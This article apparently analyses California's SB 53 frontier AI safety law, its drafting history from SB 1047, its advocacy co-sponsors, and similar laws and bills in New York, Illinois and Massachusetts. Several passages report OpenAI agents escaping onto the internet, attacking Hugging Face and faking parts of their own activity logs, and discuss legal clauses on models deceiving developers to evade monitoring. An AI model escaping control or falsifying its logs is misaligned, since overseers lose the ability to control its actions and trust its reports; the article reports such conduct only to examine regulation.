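# What the Groups Behind California's SB 53 Want Other States to Do About Frontier AI

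## The senator, the three groups and the law they passed

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their plans for preventing disasters, follow those plans, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. It was the first state law specifically on such models, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. There was no comprehensive federal law either, so legislators in other states had to decide whether to copy California or try something stronger.

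Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws because states serve as laboratories, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. The idea of states as "laboratories of democracy" goes back to Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who argued in a 1932 dissent that a single state could try out a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. Other states can then adopt the policy if it works.

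Brandeis's reasoning allows a state either to copy SB 53, treating California's experiment as a success, or to start a new experiment by passing a stricter law. But the reasoning fits AI imperfectly. A handful of companies train these models and sell them in every state, so one state's rules can affect people far outside it. Anyone in Texas, for example, can read the safety plans that California requires companies to publish.

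### The author and the co-sponsors

Wiener will soon leave the state senate. In November 2026 he beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor, for the San Francisco seat in the US House of Representatives that Nancy Pelosi gives up in January, as Torrez and Seldon (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Newsroom America reported that his campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from the AI developer Anthropic. When opponents criticised the money, Wiener replied that he had earned the group's support by being the first American lawmaker to get AI regulation passed.

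Wiener is now asking Congress to go well beyond SB 53. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he called for a block on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds more capable versions of itself) until strong guardrails exist, if they ever do. He also wants a cap on the computing power used for AI research and training, and "a real regulator". These federal demands don't by themselves show what he wants from other states.

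Three advocacy groups co-sponsored SB 53. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps draft and promote it but cannot vote on it.

Encode describes itself as a small, "pro-human pro-AI" advocacy team. Sneha Revanur is its founder and president, Adam Billen is one of two co-executive directors, and Nathan Calvin is general counsel. The group works on many AI issues, and lists among its wins a federal law against deepfake pornography and a provision on keeping humans in charge of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Its money comes from individual donors and foundations, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It refuses funding from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies.

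The leading voices at the Secure AI Project are Nick Beckstead, Thomas Woodside and Scott Wisor. Woodside, a co-founder, gave a fair idea of the group's priorities when he welcomed proposals from Newsom's administration in November 2026. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, includes Woodside's praise for three measures that SB 53 lacks: mandatory evaluators embedded in AI companies, legally binding minimum safety standards, and state power to issue orders in an emergency.

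Economic Security California Action has a different focus. Its director, Teri Olle, mainly objects to who owns the computers. In its statement *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), the group objected that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold the infrastructure AI depends on, and it wanted a public alternative.

### What SB 53 requires

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative record, shows that the Assembly approved the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025 and that the Senate agreed to the final text by 29 to 8 the next day.

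The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers very few companies. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

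The law also targets a narrow set of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm to one person, such as a teenager who gets lethal advice from a chatbot, is left to other laws. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

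Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses in-house. The company decides what to say on each subject. For example, it must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum amount of assessment. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

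A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must give the reason and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments of in-house use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

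**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, and the report goes to whichever police or public safety agency fits the case. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authority, and death or injury results;
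- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

That is a high bar. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. When an attack like that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 requires the developer to report it only if the deception clause applies. The law exempts individual reports from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised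 yearly summary.

**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not silence or punish an employee who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a manager. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act gives covered employees strong protection in retaliation cases, according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Once an employee proves that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who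 reported a monthly update.

**CalCompute.** The act also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster for research and other work in the public interest, housed within the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts is to design the cluster, estimate its cost and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. This part of the act takes effect only if the state funds it.

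**Local rules and the yearly review.** Cities and counties may not make their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the ban also covers rules adopted since 1 January 2025. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit the technology. The department can recommend changes but not make them. Those definitions include the 10^26 and $500 million figures, so California may later change numbers that other states have copied.

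### When a company breaks its own promise

A dispute from February 2026 shows how the central duty works. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. That framework calls for special safeguards to stop high-risk models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Calvin, of Encode, who had read the documents, said "it doesn't look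 ambiguous to me."

If the Attorney General agreed with the Midas Project, he could sue OpenAI. Only he can sue under SB 53, so neither the watchdog nor a rival company could bring the case. He could claim that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework, and that it made a materially false or misleading statement about complying. The act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest misreading of the ambiguous framework could defeat the second claim. That excuse doesn't apply to the first claim, so the court would have to decide what the framework required.

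If the state won, the penalty would depend on how serious the violation was, up to $1 million for each one. For a company that only just passes the $500 million revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation. (The act doesn't define how to count violations, and a good deal could hang on that.)

The state could not use SB 53 to take the model off the market or to impose the missing safeguard. It also could not stop OpenAI from changing the promise for its next model, provided the company published the change and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework had never promised the safeguard, there would be no breach. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, summarized the law's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Johnston is right that the company chooses how demanding its plan is, but his summary is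 a little unfair, since the plan must cover the ten subjects and stops being voluntary once the company publishes it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office can also use other laws, because SB 53 adds to existing law without replacing any of it. When the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the caption of the Attorney General's complaint cited unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. In November 2026, Newsom's administration proposed filling some of the gaps. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists three measures as new: baseline standards set by the state, mandatory outside oversight and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

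### What they said the law achieved

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. He argued that California had a role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies" beyond its borders while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

Senator Scott Wiener's office made a more limited case in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, issued that September while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. It said the bill created a level playing field by turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The office was proudest of two requirements. Companies would have to post their safety plans publicly, whereas the European Union's AI Act has them disclose theirs privately to a government agency. They would also have to report dangerous deception by their own models, which the office called a world first. The office also stressed that SB 53 created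 no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. It asked nothing of other states itself, and the one remark about a "model for the nation" came from a supporter, the head of the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network.

On its website in 2026, Encode credits SB 53 with making frontier companies be open about their safety measures and with protecting employees who speak up. It calls the law the nation's first of its kind but reserves the word "strongest" for a later law in Illinois.

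Olle emphasized a different part of the bill. When the Assembly passed SB 53, she called it a "breakthrough for anyone who believes technology should serve the public good", and the first achievement she named was CalCompute, which would open computing power to researchers and entrepreneurs whom big technology companies had locked out. She named safety and transparency second, though the Economic Security California Action headline gave them and CalCompute equal prominence. She urged Newsom to sign the bill and "make CalCompute a reality", which would also require funding. A state that copied every safety duty in SB 53 but left out the public computers would omit what Olle had put first.

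## From SB 1047 to SB 53: what was dropped and what has come back

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. His first, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September. Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both bills. The third sponsor of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored only SB 53.

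Both bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but SB 1047 demanded much more of developers. It would have barred them from releasing a model that was too dangerous, whereas SB 53 makes them explain how they judge the danger. The table below compares SB 1047's final text with SB 53 as enacted, and also draws on an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) prepared for SB 53's hearing on 11 September 2025.

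| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Main duties: frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | In place before training starts | Published and followed; no fixed standard |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Release | Ban if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; developer publishes a report |
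| Third-party audits | Every year | None |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; state can seek damages | No new liability for harm |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models, with power to update which models the law covers | No board; Department of Technology advises |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk); most categories require actual harm |
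| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety records and required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. SB 53 has neither provision.

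### What the liability rule was

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would not have made them liable for every harm their models caused. If a developer broke the act, the Attorney General could have sued for damages and a court order. The percentage penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Victims could not have sued under these provisions and would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law.

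Some summaries of SB 1047 omit that developers would have owed penalties only if they violated the bill. The committee's analysis describes penalties for developers whose model caused harm, and *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes liability for releasing a model that causes critical harm. A developer that had taken reasonable care and met its other duties would have owed no penalty, even after a disaster. Opponents went further and claimed that developers could go to jail when other people misused their products. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls that claim misleading.

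The penalties were still large and would have grown with the cost of training. A developer that spent $100 million on computing power to train a model could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom's main complaint was that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not object to the state acting alone.

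Governor Newsom was under heavy pressure to veto SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, counted 165 companies and organisations registered as opponents. Eight California members of Congress wrote to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, another San Francisco news site. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

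SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to Newsom than the complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. That complaint can't fully explain his veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and adds a revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups raised the same objection to SB 53, pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with far fewer resources.

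### How SB 53 grew, then shrank

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group had reported. At first the bill mainly covered CalCompute and whistleblowers, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0.

The experts' final report, published in June, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more disclosure, incident reports, wider whistleblower protection and outside assessment of models. On 9 July Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was adding published safety frameworks and incident reports to the bill. The new version did not require audits. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* said it struck "the right balance" between innovation and guardrails. One of his social media posts about it ended "No liability", as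 MultiState noted.

The audit requirement came from the Assembly, the Legislature's lower house. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) argued that companies should not judge their own compliance, and Wiener agreed to add yearly third-party audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give a young auditing industry four years to grow. An auditor would have checked whether a company had substantially followed its safety framework and listed any passages too unclear to check. The second task is directly relevant to the February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's "ambiguous" framework, although the audits would have started too late to help with it.

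Wiener also agreed that companies should disclose whether they could shut down a model, which was much weaker than SB 1047's requirement that they be able to do it.

The amendments of 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote, removed the audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener told fellow legislators that the amendments also moved risk assessments of in-house models out of public view.

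Who asked for each cut is still unclear. In late August, Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry while trying to win over Newsom, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). His spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Mebust said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had talked with TechNet, an industry group. When the Public Press asked who had edited which lines, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

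The July text's $10 million maximum fine, since cut to $1 million, applied only to a company that knowingly broke the law a second time in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a first such violation was $1 million, the same as today. For a harmless accidental violation, such as a late report, the July maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The enacted law has no such grace period and allows fines of up to $1 million for any violation, depending on severity. On paper, this makes it harsher towards minor offenders, which is why the trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

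The cut to incident reporting has already mattered. Under the July text, a company had to report any unauthorised access to its model weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and any model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring. Under the September text, it has to report unauthorised access or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and deception only if it involves a materially higher catastrophic risk.

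The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by the research nonprofit METR. The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report the faked logs. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

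### A sound design, or what could pass?

Wiener told the September 2025 hearing that safety and innovation were compatible and that SB 53 was "very light touch". In November he said he had no plans to update it, the San Francisco Public Press reported. In February 2026 he said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

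The Hugging Face attack changed his emphasis. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local in September 2026 about the warnings behind SB 1047. He believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he may be right, since the bill counted failures of a developer's controls as incidents even when nobody was hurt. But the failure had to demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that its agents were only trying to steal the answers to a test.

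Woodside, of the Secure AI Project, gave the clearest argument for SB 53's design. He argued that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so the state should first collect information to guide later rules. He called the bill's transparency rules "evidence-generating policy." His group had made a similar case in its July 2025 letter to the committee, where it listed four recommendations from Newsom's experts that SB 53 put into practice. Audits were not among them. The group also stressed that the bill required little of companies beyond what they already did voluntarily.

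The September cuts weakened the law by Woodside's own standard, which is how much evidence it produces, because companies do not have to report model thefts that hurt nobody. Woodside explained to the San Francisco Public Press that such thefts matter because someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the narrower whistleblower rules in December 2025. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, some might use it unfairly, and that Encode took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. After the attack, his colleague Calvin regretted that SB 1047 had not become law. He told Mission Local that if it had, California could have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent such losses of control.

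Calvin's example was METR's investigation with Redwood Research, another safety group. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily and limited them to 18 days of events, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Calvin thought they had done a good job but had said little about "OpenAI's organizational failures". A mandatory audit might have gone further, though one that only checks whether a company followed its own plan could miss a failure the plan doesn't cover.

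None of these accounts quotes Billen, of Encode, or Olle, of Economic Security California Action, on what SB 53 dropped from SB 1047. Olle's top priority, CalCompute, was in SB 1047 and stayed in every version of SB 53.

The drafting history suggests that the omissions don't all have the same explanation. Wiener had already left out liability, the release ban and mandatory shutdown when he expanded the bill in July, so the September bargaining can't explain their absence, though the veto of SB 1047 may. He accepted audits, broader incident reports and protection for contractors but then gave them up to meet opponents' objections, so "what could pass" better explains why those provisions are missing.

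### The critics

Supporters of the early drafts were among the most disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, told the San Francisco Public Press that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, found the narrower protection "concerning". Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that also helps fund Encode, objected to the new limits on incident reports. She told the Public Press that the theft of a model's weights should be a "huge red flag" before anyone gets hurt.

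Some of the newsroom's own criticism is overstated. The fine of up to $1 million is for failing to publish, report or follow a plan, and it doesn't rule out other lawsuits, yet the newsroom divided it by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. The law also protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger in advance, although a table in the newsroom's December article lists whistleblowers as unprotected before harm occurs. The article's criticism that SB 53 covers far fewer workers than comparable laws for aviation, cars and railways is better supported. Wiener replied that the law was the first to protect people who report unsafe practices that may be legal, but the newsroom found that laws in other industries had done so for years.

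The dispute continued during Wiener's campaign for Congress. Saikat Chakrabarti, a rival candidate, said that Wiener had worked with the AI lobby "to water down AI regulations in California", New India Abroad reported. *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates* (Stoll, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Wiener and Chan argued on stage about the Public Press's coverage. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

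### What came back in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling on AI companies to make an independently verified agreement to slow frontier development until safety research caught up (Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

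California also passed two laws about auditors (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve "independent verification organizations" that AI companies may hire. The criteria for approving these organisations are due by 1 May 2027. If someone later sues a company over harm, a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. AB 1405 is by Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had put audits into SB 53. From 2029, it requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a public register and meet standards of independence. The two laws address the shortage of qualified auditors that had led the committee to delay SB 53's audits until 2030, but neither restores those audits or requires a developer to hire an auditor. Moses reports no position on either law from Wiener or the three co-sponsors.

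Newsom went further on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, two years after rejecting tougher ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). According to Moses, Executive Order N-9-26 directed agencies to speed up the two audit laws and to make recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Embedded auditors would go beyond both SB 1047 and SB 53, but the other three subjects revive something that SB 1047 contained or that SB 53 lost in September 2025.

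Moses was still waiting for the recommendations when the deadline arrived. The proposals that Newsom's administration announced that month closely match the order's list, so at least the outline of the recommendations is now public. Woodside welcomed the proposals. Before Newsom issued the order, Calvin had called for mandatory audits.

Most of these proposals would need new legislation to bind companies. California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, the month Wiener moves to Congress, so a new governor and a Legislature without Wiener will decide whether to bring back the audits.

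## What the groups backed in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

California has not yet decided whether to bring back audits. Illinois already requires them, and the Massachusetts Senate has voted for something stricter. New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than SB 53, but the governor then negotiated it down to something close to California's law.

### New York: a release ban that didn't last

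The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the New York legislature in the summer of 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Like SB 1047, it banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Enforcing that ban would have been a new state experiment of the kind Brandeis described, because SB 53 has no such ban.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Pressure from the tech industry had conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the agreed version followed parts of SB 53 closely. Hochul wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". The legislature still had to pass the changes as a separate bill, which members introduced on 6 January, according to the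 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed that bill on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

For three months, New York had a signed law that its authors had promised to replace, and some descriptions of the RAISE Act still include duties that are no longer in it, most notably audits. In July 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that New York requires a single independent audit when a company first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The final text suggests otherwise. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the entire earlier article with a new one, and none of the new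 article's ten section headings mentions audits or whistleblowers. The headings alone aren't conclusive, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the final act omits both.

The final act still goes beyond SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay assessments that fund the state's oversight. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature. That power could matter more than the shorter deadline, depending on how the office uses it. The act's statement of intent mentions developers "taking due care", but the state can't enforce that language as a duty.

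The groups' views on Hochul's rewrite are harder to establish than their work in Illinois. Encode calls the Illinois law the nation's strongest on its website, which is one indirect hint of its view.

### Illinois: someone else checks the homework

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0. Most of the act is SB 53 with the names of the state agencies changed. The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, and list of ten subjects that a safety framework must cover.

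Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably go unreported there too. Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. From 2027 large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency, name their major owners and share the cost of running the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the mandatory independent audit the most notable addition. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework start on 1 January 2028.

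Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays an outside auditor once a year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

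The auditor then decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements about risk. The auditor's report must describe any material departures and the company's reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

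Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon. The auditor can ask for the records and check that the test took place before release. If the company skipped the test, the auditor reports that. But if the test was far too easy, the company may still pass if the framework never said how hard it had to be. The audit also leaves out the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, except where the framework covers how the company responds to incidents.

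Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, argued for the audit while SB 315 was before the legislature. He told WIRED that AI companies currently "grade their own homework" and that the bill would have an independent auditor check whether they keep their safety commitments (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). Companies still write those commitments themselves, and Wisor acknowledged this limitation at the signing. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework lists and have an auditor confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law "a huge step forward" and said the next step was more outside evaluation of the models' risks, including judgments about when they are ready for release.

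Encode's word "strongest" is fair if it refers to frontier safety laws that states have enacted, because neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to check its compliance. It would also have been fair to call SB 315 a modest addition to SB 53. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* called the bill "functionally the same" as the two earlier laws.

Dougherty lists the Secure AI Project's Wisor among the advocates who helped shape the bill. Wisor testified to legislators that three leading developers had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Later amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect companies' confidential information. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports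 that these changes addressed concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the emergency management agency, but does not specify who sought which change. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the act.

A company can satisfy SB 315 by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois.

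### An experiment the Secure AI Project opposed

States can also use their freedom to experiment to weaken the rules. The Secure AI Project opposed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit AI companies' liability. According to WIRED, the bill would let AI labs avoid liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI had supported the bill, but its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later said the company's blanket support was an oversight and that it had never backed the liability shield.

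So the Secure AI Project's support for state action depends on what the state does. SB 315 leaves liability roughly unchanged. Victims can't sue a company for breaking the act, but the act preserves their rights under other laws, so they can still sue for negligence. SB 3444 would have reduced the pressure that such lawsuits put on companies, and it isn't clear that requiring companies to publish safety plans would make up for that.

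### Massachusetts: checking the model as well as the paperwork

On 23 July 2026, less than three weeks after Wisor described his next step, the Massachusetts Senate took up an amendment that would achieve much of it. The amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly compliance audit, closely modelled on the Illinois one, and a separate independent evaluation of the dangers of a company's models. Encode and the Secure AI Project support the proposal, which would go further than both SB 53 and the Illinois law.

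The amendment would require evaluations "not less than once every 120 days", or about every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* gives the four-month figure, but some reports say every six months, possibly because large developers would also have to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. They would have to hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each report. A company that updates its report only twice a year would therefore face some evaluations with no new report to review.

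The risk reports would disclose more than SB 53 requires. They would cover models that a company uses only in-house, if those are materially more capable than anything it has released. The company would have to show enough of its evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. It would also have to say whether each type of risk had risen or fallen since the last report.

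The table compares the Illinois audit with the proposed Massachusetts evaluation.

| | Audit (Illinois) | Evaluation (Massachusetts Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and disclosure rules? | How great is each type of catastrophic risk? |
| Frequency | Once a year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Necessary materials, including unredacted documents | The same, plus the most capable models |
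| Who publishes the report | The company | The evaluator |
| Earliest start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

In the biological weapons example, an Illinois auditor would check whether the company ran the test it had promised. A Massachusetts evaluator could decide that the test was too easy, examine the model and publish a different conclusion. The evaluator would also have to assess how far the models could automate AI research, and whether that made the other risks worse or harder to monitor. If the evaluator thought the company's risk report was wrong or too heavily redacted, the evaluation would have to cover that too.

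Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, opposes the evaluations. In an interview for *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), he compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and said Massachusetts would have someone take the engine apart and put it back together every few months. That is a reasonable description of the extra work, but whether it counts against the bill depends on how likely one thinks it is that something is wrong with the AI models.

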